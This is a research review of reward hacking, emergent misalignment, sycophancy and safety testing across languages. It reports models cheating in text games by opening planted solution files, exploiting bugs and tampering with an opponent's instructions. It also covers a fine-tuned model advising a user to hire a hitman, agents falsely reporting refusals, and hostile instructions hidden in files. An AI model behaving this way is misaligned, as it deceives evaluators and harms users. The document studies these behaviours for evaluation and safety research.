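Some groups may rate more generously than others, since surveys have found that some choose extreme answers more often. But those surveys don't show how people rate chatbots. Comparing average ratings from ordinary use wouldn't show whether generosity differs either, because the model may give worse answers in one of the languages. Researchers would need to show people in several countries the same answers, in carefully checked translations, including some that flatter the user and some that correct a mistake.

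A model can also improve its ratings by not asking angry customers for them, as in the customer-service test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. A translated version would need customers whose anger is equally easy to recognise in each language. Otherwise, a model might seem more honest in a language with politer complaints only because it couldn't tell which customers would rate it badly.

An older study shows that a biased reward model doesn't always bias the language model trained with it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) gave the Starling reward model 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. On average, it rated the US above 99.4% of other countries, and its ranking closely resembled American public opinion. Yet the language model trained with it did not adopt the ranking. Ryan and colleagues suggest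 that the reward didn't change the answers because such questions rarely came up in preference training.

They also found that training favoured American English, but most of the effect came before preference training. They had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a word game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers of English. Supervised fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed the results much less, so the reward doesn't necessarily cause a model to serve some users worse than others.

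### Planted shortcuts in English games

Researchers would need to offer a model the same shortcut in each language to find out whether it is more inclined to cheat in some of them. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a suitable test in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, but only in English. Models play text games such as Wordle, in which they guess a five-letter word, and can open files on a simulated computer. The researchers planted shortcuts on that computer, including a file with the solution and a bug in the game's code. In games against another model, the player can also read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees.

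The software records a hack when a model uses one of these shortcuts, so the test needs no judge model. This would be a great advantage when comparing languages, because opening a file looks the same in the log whether the prompt was in English or Swahili. Some recorded hacks may not be deliberate, since a model may open a file out of what looks like curiosity, and the prompts for the main comparison did not say that the files were off limits. However, some models wrote in their reasoning that they were cheating.

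Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 3.8% for inserting text into the opponent's view to 34.8% for exploiting bugs. A model's rate for one shortcut was a weak predictor of its rate for another. GLM-5.1, for example, read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with the opponent's view in only 5.7%. A difference between languages might also appear for one kind of hack and not for others, so a translated test should include several kinds.

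Roth and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models playing three puzzles. The mildest version told the model to win. A stronger one promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and the strongest added that another model would replace it if it lost or played too slowly. The added pressure made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under it. Instructions about fair play had a clearer effect. All five models hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less still when told not to hack or exploit bugs, though some hacking continued.

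Threats had little effect here, whereas inducements often raised the rate sharply in the deception experiments. This may be because even the mildest prompt made winning the model's goal, so the threat added little. The experiment was also small, so an effect of 5 to 7 percentage points, such as *DeceptionBench* found for rewards and pressure, could easily have gone unnoticed. With 30 runs per model for each prompt, the 95% margin of error for a change in a rate near 50% is about 25 points for a single model and about 11 points for all five pooled.

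The effect of a prohibition may depend on how directly it names the shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Half of the runs included an instruction not to rely on strategies that would fail on new data. The instruction lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5).

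### Translated tasks and difficulty

Researchers have already translated many of the materials that a multilingual test would need. *MAPS* (2025) translated several agent benchmarks, including one made of real programming problems, into ten other languages. It measured how well agents performed and how often attacks on them succeeded, but not whether the agents cheated. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) translated games from TextArena, which Roth and colleagues also used. Native speakers checked six of the games in eight languages.

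Cheng and colleagues had two copies of the same model play each other in different languages. The English player was the strongest on average for all three small models tested, and the Hebrew player was among the weakest. If language made no difference, each copy would have won equally often. In the game of Nim, which has a known winning strategy, two of the models mentioned and used the strategy far less in Arabic and Hebrew.

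Roth and colleagues found that models generally hacked more as the games became harder, so if a game is harder for a model in Hebrew, the model may cheat more in Hebrew for that reason alone. A model has a fair chance of winning Wordle honestly with six guesses, but not with two. In one such game, a model read the code and saw that the program completed short guesses with letters from the secret word, so entering a single letter would reveal the rest.

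Poor translation can have the same effect. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) revised the translations of an agent benchmark after finding that some questions no longer matched their answers. The revision raised agents' success rates by up to 32.7%. When a translation error makes the correct answer count as wrong, a shortcut may be the only way to get a high score, so it would be unfair to compare results on that version with results on an English version without the error.

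Weaker language skills could also reduce hacking, because the model has to find the shortcut first. The rate of hacking is

P(hack) = P(find) · P(use, once found)

Suppose a model finds the solution file in 60% of English runs and uses it in half of those, while in Hebrew it finds the file in 40% of runs and uses it in three-quarters of those. The hack rate is 30% in both languages, although the model is much more likely to cheat in Hebrew once it finds the file.

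Roth and colleagues' results show that reward hacking can depend heavily on how easily a model can find the shortcut. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 always opened the solution file when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. Giving the location in every language would separate willingness to use the shortcut from skill at finding it, but it might also imply permission, and rates near 100% would hide differences between languages. Experimenters could instead record whether each model found the shortcut and calculate how often it then used it.

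They could also adjust the difficulty until the model wins equally often in each language when no shortcuts are available. Tower of Hanoi and sliding puzzles suit this because the moves are the same in every language. Wordle is a poor fit because a Hebrew version would need different words and might be harder for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

### Translated threats and prohibitions

If the English results hold in other languages, mistranslating a threat should affect reward hacking less than mistranslating a rule, because the threat has almost no effect in English and translation can't weaken it much. The threat could still have a larger effect in another language, for instance if training made the model more responsive to such threats there. But detecting a difference between two small effects takes thousands of runs, and this experiment had only 30 per model.

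Translation is more likely to change the meaning of a prohibition. The English version tells models to avoid "any hacks or unintended behaviors". If a translator chooses a word for "hack" that means breaking into someone else's computer, the rule might seem to allow opening a file that the model already has access to. Before comparing hack rates, researchers should ask native speakers whether the translated rule forbids each of the planted shortcuts.

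Adapting the prompt to a local culture could change the effect further by replacing the reason given for the rule. For example, it might say that cheating would embarrass the model's team, or that a senior colleague expects the model to play fairly. The English experiment compared only plain instructions, so its results can't be used to predict which appeal would work best. Researchers would need to test each appeal in both English and the local language.

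The language of the prompt may matter less if the model reasons in English. When Cheng and colleagues gave one model the rules of noughts and crosses in German but had it reason in English, it closed 89% of the gap between its German and English play. In a simple version of poker, reasoning in a language the model was better at helped much less. A test of reward hacking should therefore vary the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt.

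## Does misbehaviour learned in one language appear in others?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that teaches a model to hack rewards in one language and then tests it in another. Two related experiments give some idea of the likely result. One team trained a model on insecure text in English, and another trained models on harmless text in nine languages. Both kinds of training changed how models behaved in languages absent from the training examples. How far such a change spreads probably depends on how much of a model's internal machinery is shared between languages.

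### Features that languages share

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer adjusts a long list of numbers and passes it to the next. Researchers search these numbers for features, which are patterns that become active when the text has a certain property, such as being in German or mentioning a season.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, depending on the model. They traced which early features activate which later ones using a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates a model's calculations with a large set of features, few of which are active at once.

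To measure how multilingual a feature is, they took equal amounts of text from each language and calculated the share p(l) of the feature's activity that fell in language l. The score is

−Σ p(l) log p(l) / log 5

A feature that is active equally often in all five languages scores 1, and one that is active in only one language scores 0. A feature with 80% of its activity in German and 5% in each of the other four languages scores 0.48.

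In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The models therefore seem to process the words of a particular language first, then represent the content with features shared by many languages, and finally use language-specific features to predict the next word. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, so the shared features are not simply English ones.

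Harrasse and colleagues also switched off the features for one language in the last layers and added those for another. The right word in the second language rose in the model's ranking, but making it the first choice usually took further changes. This experiment is better evidence that these features help select the output language than a correlation would be. However, most of the models had fewer than 200 million parameters, and the smallest ones, with only four layers, did not show the pattern. It did appear in Llama 3.2 1B, a larger model that the team had not trained.

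### Which habits should spread?

A simplified calculation shows what shared features imply for training. Suppose that a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user is w · h, where h lists how active each feature is and w lists the weight of each feature. If training rewards agreement in an English conversation, it adds a small multiple η of that conversation's activations to the weights. The tendency to agree then rises by

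η · h(English) · h(English)

in the same conversation, and by

η · h(English) · h(Hindi)

in the Hindi version. Only features that are active in both languages contribute to the second product. If shared features make up 80% of the first product and are just as active in Hindi, the tendency rises 80% as much in Hindi as in English.

Real networks are more complicated than this calculation, but it suggests that habits that depend on shared features, such as siding with the user or searching for an answer file, should spread to other languages. A habit tied to surface wording, such as overusing one English phrase, should mostly stay in English. Many habits will be a mixture, and it may be hard to tell in advance which kind a reward has produced.

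### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after the same training was about 50%.

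This broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on examples in which users openly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The second comparison is more informative because the code was the same as in the original bad examples. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the examples seem to reveal, not just their content. A general readiness to harm the user has little to do with English wording, so features shared across languages could plausibly carry it into other languages.

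The form of the prompt matters too, though. The team also trained GPT-4o on number sequences full of figures with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. That model gave the most misaligned answers when the questions had the same format as the training examples. Similarly, the models trained on insecure code misbehaved more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code. A question translated into Hindi is less like the English training examples, so the rate of misaligned answers could fall in Hindi for the same reason.

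The language of a prompt could also determine whether a model misbehaves. Betley and colleagues found that training can produce a model that misbehaves only when a certain word appears in the prompt. If the training examples had bad answers in English and good ones in Hindi, a model could similarly learn to misbehave only in English. Training only on English examples doesn't teach it this distinction.

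### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

In those experiments, the models imitated bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment in reasoning models. This is closer to incentive-driven misbehaviour, because the model discovers the bad behaviour on its own and the reward reinforces it.

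Learning to hack rewards can have this wider effect, but not reliably. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with three flaws in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the flaws and told the models not to exploit them, but all four still learned to exploit them in most runs. In another version, the models learned about the flaws only from about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles. Both Olmo models then learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

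In the four Olmo runs of the second version, the models misbehaved in 15% to 65% of cases on the Frame Colleague test, but in only 2% to 4% on questions from Betley and colleagues. When Golechha and colleagues ran the same training with the flaws removed, the smaller Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, which makes it less clear how much of its misbehaviour came from hacking.

Such low rates would make it hard to compare languages. If the rate is 3% in English and half that in Swahili, a study needs about 1,500 independent answers per language for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rate is 65% in English, about 35 answers per language are enough to detect a fall by half. A cross-language study should therefore include tests on which the English-trained model misbehaves often.

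Hacking itself doesn't always spread far, even within English. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for hacks in programming tasks. Its hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new programming problems, but only slightly on another set and on tasks that involved writing ordinary text. A low hack rate in another language, such as Swahili, may therefore reflect the choice of test more than the language.

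*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes materials that would suit a cross-language experiment. Its training environment has 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and a model can pass by ending the program before the tests run or by copying in the expected outputs. A second version of the environment closes these loopholes. Researchers could train one copy of a model on each version, with all instructions in English, and then offer both copies new loopholes in several languages. The effect of learning to hack in language L would be

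T(L) = p(L, loopholes) − p(L, no loopholes)

where p is how often each copy exploits the new loopholes. Dividing T(Swahili) by T(English) would show what share of the effect had crossed over. Repeating the experiment with Swahili instructions in training would show whether habits travel equally well in the other direction.

### English training tested in eight languages

The most direct evidence comes from *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, by Joana da Matta and five colleagues. They trained Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on insecure text in English and tested it in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Emergent misalignment appeared in all eight languages, but to different degrees.

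They also found signs of a shared "misalignment direction" inside the network. A model's internal numbers can be treated as coordinates in a space with many dimensions, and a direction is a way of moving through that space. Researchers often find one by averaging these numbers over harmful answers and subtracting the average over ordinary answers. Da Matta and colleagues found the most transfer in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with the misalignment direction. This matches the simplified calculation, in which the change in each language depends on what it shares with English.

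The published abstract doesn't give the rate in any language, before or after training, or explain how the team judged the answers. Cohere wrote in *Tiny Aya in the wild* (July 2026) that the full work would appear soon. For now, the result is evidence that misalignment can spread from English, but it isn't enough to estimate how much spreads.

Misalignment rates in each language would not be enough to show how much misbehaviour transfers, because a model may write nonsense in its weaker languages. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned only if a judge finds it both harmful and coherent. Suppose that 20% of the coherent answers are harmful in both English and Yoruba, but 95% of the English answers are coherent and only 50% of the Yoruba ones. The misalignment rate among all answers would be 19% in English and 10% in Yoruba, so the transfer would look only about half complete. Also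 reporting the rate among coherent answers would show that it is the same in both languages.

According to Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, about 30% of Tiny Aya's answers to harmful prompts that mix languages were confused before any further training, and about 44–45% were confused after fine-tuning in English. A test that sorted the original model's answers only into safe and unsafe would have rated 96% of them safe, although the model refused only 66% of the requests. Prompts in a single language may cause less confusion.

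Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of emergent misalignment also depend on the small set of questions most studies use, the judge and the cut-off scores. Across eight models and 13 sets of training examples, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Similarly, a model might have the same overall rate in Portuguese and Hausa but deceive users more in one language and give more dangerous advice in the other.

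The link between overlap and transfer has more than one possible explanation. The tests covered only seven languages other than English, and the languages that overlap most may also be those that Tiny Aya handles best. Languages also differ in how many features they activate. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* counted about 218 active features per token in Yoruba, but just over 100 in Hindi and Marathi. Depending on how researchers measure overlap, a language could score higher just because it activates more features.

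A stronger test would be to remove the direction from the model's internal numbers while it answers. If misbehaviour then fell in all eight languages, the direction would be part of the cause. Transfer may well be weaker in languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Yoruba, since *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that prompts in the low-resource languages it studied connect only weakly to what a model has learned about safety in English.

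### Harmless training in nine languages

Training on harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour in other languages. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write 1,000 harmless English prompts and responses and translate them into eight other languages. They trained six small open models on one language at a time, then gave each model 440 harmful requests, both in English and in the language it was trained on. The table shows the percentage of these requests that three of the models complied with before and after training.

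| Model | Training language | English requests | Requests in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | Same |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | Same |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
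| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | Same |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Training in Hindi made Gemma and Llama more compliant with harmful requests in English than training in English did. Hindi training also made Llama less compliant in Hindi. These results are inconsistent with the idea that training always changes behaviour most in the training language and less in languages more distant from it. Qwen's falling compliance rates may reflect damage to the model rather than greater caution, because it also complied less often with harmless requests.

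Hawkins and colleagues mostly compare ratios, which exaggerate changes in languages where the model's compliance rate started low. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 1B complied with 3.4 times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, and 2.4 times as many in English. The two increases are almost equal in percentage points (42.6 and 41.8). A larger model, Gemma 3 4B, complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests after training in Portuguese, but a developer who trained and tested it only in English would have seen almost no change in its answers.

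The size of the internal change did not reliably predict the change in behaviour. In five of the six models, training in English changed the internal representations more than training in other languages did, yet it often changed compliance with English requests the least. The pattern also differed between model families, so a finding about how the effects of training spread between languages in Llama may not hold for Gemma.

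With nine languages, there are 81 combinations of training and test language. The study covers only 17 of them, because it tested each model just in English and in the model's training language. It can't show, for example, whether training in Portuguese affects a model's behaviour in Hindi.

Although complying with harmful requests is not incentive-driven misbehaviour, and nothing in the training rewarded it, these results show how much a model's behaviour can change without any bad examples. A study that trains a model on insecure English text and finds more misbehaviour in Turkish therefore needs a second copy trained on harmless English text for comparison. Otherwise, fine-tuning in general could account for part of the apparent spread of misalignment.

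### Response length

Even a comparison of good and bad examples can mislead if the two differ superficially. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The first stage made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

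The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, the model's rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign it again. Without this check, researchers could have concluded that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse.

Translation also often changes a text's length in tokens, because tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others. For this reason alone, sets of examples with the same content in English and Hindi may have different effects. This matters more for Hawkins and colleagues' comparison of training languages than for the Tiny Aya study, which trained only in English. Length could still affect the Tiny Aya results if the judge treated long and short answers differently.

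Rao and colleagues also found that internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to emergent misalignment did not consistently match the model's behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about the shared direction in Tiny Aya until someone tests the model with that direction removed.

They reproduced emergent misalignment itself, so their results cast less doubt on it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* presents new sets of training examples that cause it more consistently. It also reports that models can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that becoming harmful in general is a more stable and efficient way to fit the examples. If the same is true of languages, a model may become harmful in every language more easily than in English alone.

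### ChatGPT's goblins

A reward can affect a model's behaviour outside the setting where the developer applies it, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that its models began to use goblins and gremlins heavily in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later traced the habit to its training for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for a playful, nerdy style tended to favour answers with creature words over other answers to the same problem.

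The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many as any other response. OpenAI gave the reward only when the prompt described the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. The absolute increases may still have differed greatly, since a rise from 1% to 10% and one from 0.01% to 0.1% are both tenfold.

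The habit spread unevenly across ChatGPT's personality settings. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4% in the Nerdy personality, 737.3% in Quirky and 452.9% in Cynical, but changed little in Professional and Efficient, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Northeastern Global News (2026). A rewarded habit may spread most to settings that resemble the one where it was rewarded, much as emergent misalignment is strongest when a question resembles the training examples.

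OpenAI gives no figures for other languages. The company also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which suggests a general tendency to mention odd creatures rather than a habit with one word. Features shared across languages could carry that tendency into Spanish or Hindi. Researchers could check by counting creature metaphors in each language across successive versions of the model.

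ChatGPT also has verbal habits specific to Chinese. Joe Wilkins writes in Futurism, citing a report in WIRED, that it often offers Chinese users support with the phrase "I will catch you steadily". The tendency to comfort users may not be limited to Chinese, so counting the phrase alone would miss the part of the habit most likely to appear in other languages.

Habits can also spread through training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI found many creature words in its fine-tuning examples, and describes a loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. If a developer translated such answers from English into Hindi, mentions of goblins would enter the Hindi training data even if the model shared no features between the two languages. An experiment on shared features would therefore need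 to exclude translated model outputs from the training data.

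## Does safety training done mainly in English hold in other languages?

If training in English can spread bad behavior to other languages, it might spread good behavior too. Developers depend on this because they rarely do safety training in other languages. When researchers test models with harmful requests, they usually find that the models behave somewhat worse outside English, and the gap grows when users try to trick the model. Far fewer studies have tested whether training helps models resist incentives to misbehave across many languages, and most of those are about sycophancy.

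### A government test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes joint tests of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, by government AI safety bodies from eight countries and the European Union. The tests were in English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Farsi, French, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. Speakers of each language judged whether the replies were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

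On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and the rates in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. The models did worst on prompts in which users tried to trick them. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of those prompts.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy, the two models scored about 8 and 14 points lower in English than in their best other language. With 148 privacy prompts per language, the margin of error for such a gap is roughly 8 to 10 points. Comparing English with the best of several languages also makes some gap likely by chance, so only the 14-point gap is worth much attention.

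A model can fail at the same overall rate in two languages while failing on different prompts. When English and Cantonese replies were compared, the reply was acceptable only in English about as often as it was acceptable only in Cantonese. Most of these mismatches came from real differences in what the models wrote.

The judge model's errors were about as large as the gaps between languages. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their main results, which avoids these errors. But most languages had few annotators, so part of the gap between two languages may reflect how strict their annotators were.

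Culture and law also affected the judgments. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct "no", so a judge looking for blunt wording could miss them. The Cantonese prompts used Hong Kong's dialect and norms, but the annotators applied the laws and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer tested anything harmful.

The test can't show how much of the models' safety came from English training. One of the two models officially supports several of the languages, and its developer may have trained it separately in those languages. To measure transfer, researchers would have to compare a model before and after safety training in English alone.

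### Agents in nine languages

The same group of governments then tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hostile instruction. A third kind contained a hidden risk, such as a password in a list of tweets to post.

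*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports a July 2025 exercise that tested two models in several languages. One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed between 14% and 35%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the first model. No language was consistently safer across the kinds of task. Because of the exercise's date, the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents at the end of 2026.

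The pass rate measures competence as well as safety. An agent failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use its tools properly. Tasks that annotators couldn't assess, for example because of a technical failure, still counted in the total. The teams had to translate parts of the tools' code, which broke some of the tools. If an agent behaved safely in half of the working tasks but translation errors broke 20% of all tasks, its pass rate would be 40% instead of 50%, even though the agent was no less safe.

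One judge model disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. Relying on the judges alone could therefore make agents look less safe in Mandarin than in other languages, even if the agents behaved identically.

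One secondary measure comes close to measuring deception. Annotators checked whether each agent's reasoning, actions and final message agreed, so an agent that carried out a harmful task and then said it had refused would fail. At least 84% of outputs passed in every case, but the failures also include ordinary confusion. The institutes could use their existing data to count false reports of refusal separately in each language, which would give some direct evidence on deception.

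### Translated prompts and local harms

Most early multilingual safety tests used prompts translated from English. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models this way, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, and found all of them much less safe in languages other than English. Results were worst in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated tests inherit the English source's idea of what is harmful. Its prompts cover 25 kinds of harm specific to each country, which the researchers derived from local institutions, platforms and laws. LinguaSafe (Ning et al., 2025) combines translated, adapted and native prompts. According to the literature review in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), it has 45,000 entries in 12 languages and found large differences between the languages.

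Local prompts are better for testing whether a model is safe for people in a particular country, but like other adapted tests, they may differ in difficulty between countries. LinguaSafe includes both translated and native prompts, so researchers can use it to test safety in one country and to compare countries, provided they report results for the two types of prompt separately.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. This fits the idea that learned behavior transfers through features that languages share.

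The same study found that requiring the smaller model, Llama 8B, to reply in the user's language could make it less safe. If judged on safety alone, a model that answers a Telugu speaker in English would score better, even if the user can't read the reply.

### Refusing a request and resisting an incentive

Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests. Tests of sycophancy, deception and reward hacking often use harmless requests, and measure whether the model carries them out honestly despite pressure or a reward for doing otherwise. An agent could refuse every request for help with fraud and still claim that its own failed software tests had passed. Even if a model refused every harmful request, that wouldn't show whether it would defend a correct answer against an angry user.

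A refusal rate also describes only one condition in each language, so it gives no information about the incentive effect D.

The governments' own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), groups refusal testing with adversarial tests of a model's safeguards. It lists separately "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Tests of sycophancy, deception and reward hacking belong mostly in that second category. The guidance deals mainly with tests of what models can do, so it covers neither category.

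Existing results also suggest that languages can rank differently on the two properties. Japanese was among the weakest languages in the government test when users tried to trick the models. Yet Pokharel and Agrawal found that Qwen 2.5 7B abandoned fewer correct answers under pressure in Japanese than in any of the other five languages they tested. This is weak evidence because the two studies used different models. Testing one model for both properties in the same languages would show whether the rankings differ.

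A correlation across languages between refusals and resistance to incentives would not show that one causes the other. A model that understands Telugu poorly may miss both a harmful request and a user's mistake. More refusal training in Telugu might then fix the first problem but not the second.

### Safety instructions that backfired

Fukui, a psychiatrist who treats sexual offenders, asked whether a safety measure that works in English could cause "iatrogenesis", meaning harm from the treatment itself, in another language. The experiments used groups of ten agents and instructed some of them to follow ethical and prosocial principles. These instructions were in the prompt, so the experiments tested translated instructions, not safety training.

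The main outcome was a composite index of collective pathology (CPI). Fukui describes this pathology as group behaviour such as suppressing dissent, violating boundaries and withdrawing from real engagement. A separate dissociation index (DI) concerns a split between outward and inward behaviour, like that of offenders who learn to express remorse without changing what they do. Higher scores are worse on both.

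| What the experiment varied | Simulations | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of instructed agents, in English and Japanese | 150 | CPI fell by 1.84 standard deviations in English and rose by 0.77 in Japanese |
| The same, in 16 languages | 1,174 | CPI fell in eight languages, and rose or did not clearly change in the other eight |
| Added instructions to think as individuals | 180 | Conformity stayed above 84%, and the agents given these instructions had the worst scores |
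| The model, using three model families | 80 | The fall in English appeared in all three, but the rise in Japanese depended on the model |

Dissociation rose in 15 of the 16 languages, including those where the CPI improved. Fukui concludes that the instructions made agents sound safer while creating problems that are harder to see.

The experiment compares groups with more and fewer instructed agents within each language, so a fixed bias in the index cancels out. If the index were only less sensitive in Japanese, that could shrink an effect but could not turn a fall into a rise.

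The reversal could still come from how the index scores speech. Fukui treats appeals to group harmony, such as "let's support each other", as a weak form of protection because they can divert attention from a particular wrong. But in Japanese, a speaker may use such a phrase to object indirectly. If the instructions led the agents to use more of these phrases, they could look worse in Japanese without doing more harm. Native speakers could check this by reading the conversations and judging whether anyone had objected.

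A high CPI is also not the same as sycophancy, deception or reward hacking. Fukui compares the agents' drift towards consensus with sycophancy, but the agents conform to one another, not to a mistaken user. The experiments included no promised reward or flawed score, so they don't show how an incentive would affect the agents in Japanese.

The Japanese result is also much less certain than the English one. Its p-value of 0.038 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.5 standard deviations, so the true rise could be negligible or very large. In some of the eight languages where the instructions did not help, they had no clear effect, so the results do not show harm in all eight.

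Fukui links the pattern to power distance, a measure of how readily people in a country accept unequal power. The correlation across the 16 languages was 0.47, with a p-value of 0.064. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.79. This includes zero, so the data are consistent with no relationship. Power distance is also scored by country, and languages such as English and Spanish are spoken in many countries with different scores.

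The experiment with three model families is the best evidence on whether language or model explains the reversal. The instructions did not backfire in Japanese in every model, so Japanese alone is probably not the cause. The effect more likely depends on the combination of language and model, perhaps because developers used different Japanese training data. The experiment's 80 simulations are too few to show whether any language causes trouble consistently, but running all 16 languages on each model would show this.

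### Prompts that reduce sycophancy

Pokharel and Agrawal tried four additions to the prompt in the final phase of their experiment. One told the model not to change its answer just because someone disagreed. Another presented the doubts as coming from other people. The last two asked for two or three sentences of reasoning before the answer, one in the language of the question and the other in English. The table shows how each addition changed true sycophancy, in percentage points.

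| Model and dataset | Rate before | Told to resist | Third person | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 48.6% | +3.5 | +1.8 | −22.0 | −22.6 |
| Llama, Global MMLU | 63.7% | −4.0 | +13.5 | −28.0 | −22.9 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 35.3% | −13.1 | −19.1 | −24.9 | −26.7 |
| Qwen, Global MMLU | 42.5% | −26.0 | −11.3 | −32.9 | −34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 21.4% | −16.4 | −5.3 | −14.7 | −18.2 |
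| GPT-5.4 mini, Global MMLU | 23.4% | −14.2 | +0.1 | −13.2 | −16.4 |

Reasoning helped every model. Telling the model to resist worked about as well for GPT-5.4 mini but did almost nothing for Llama.

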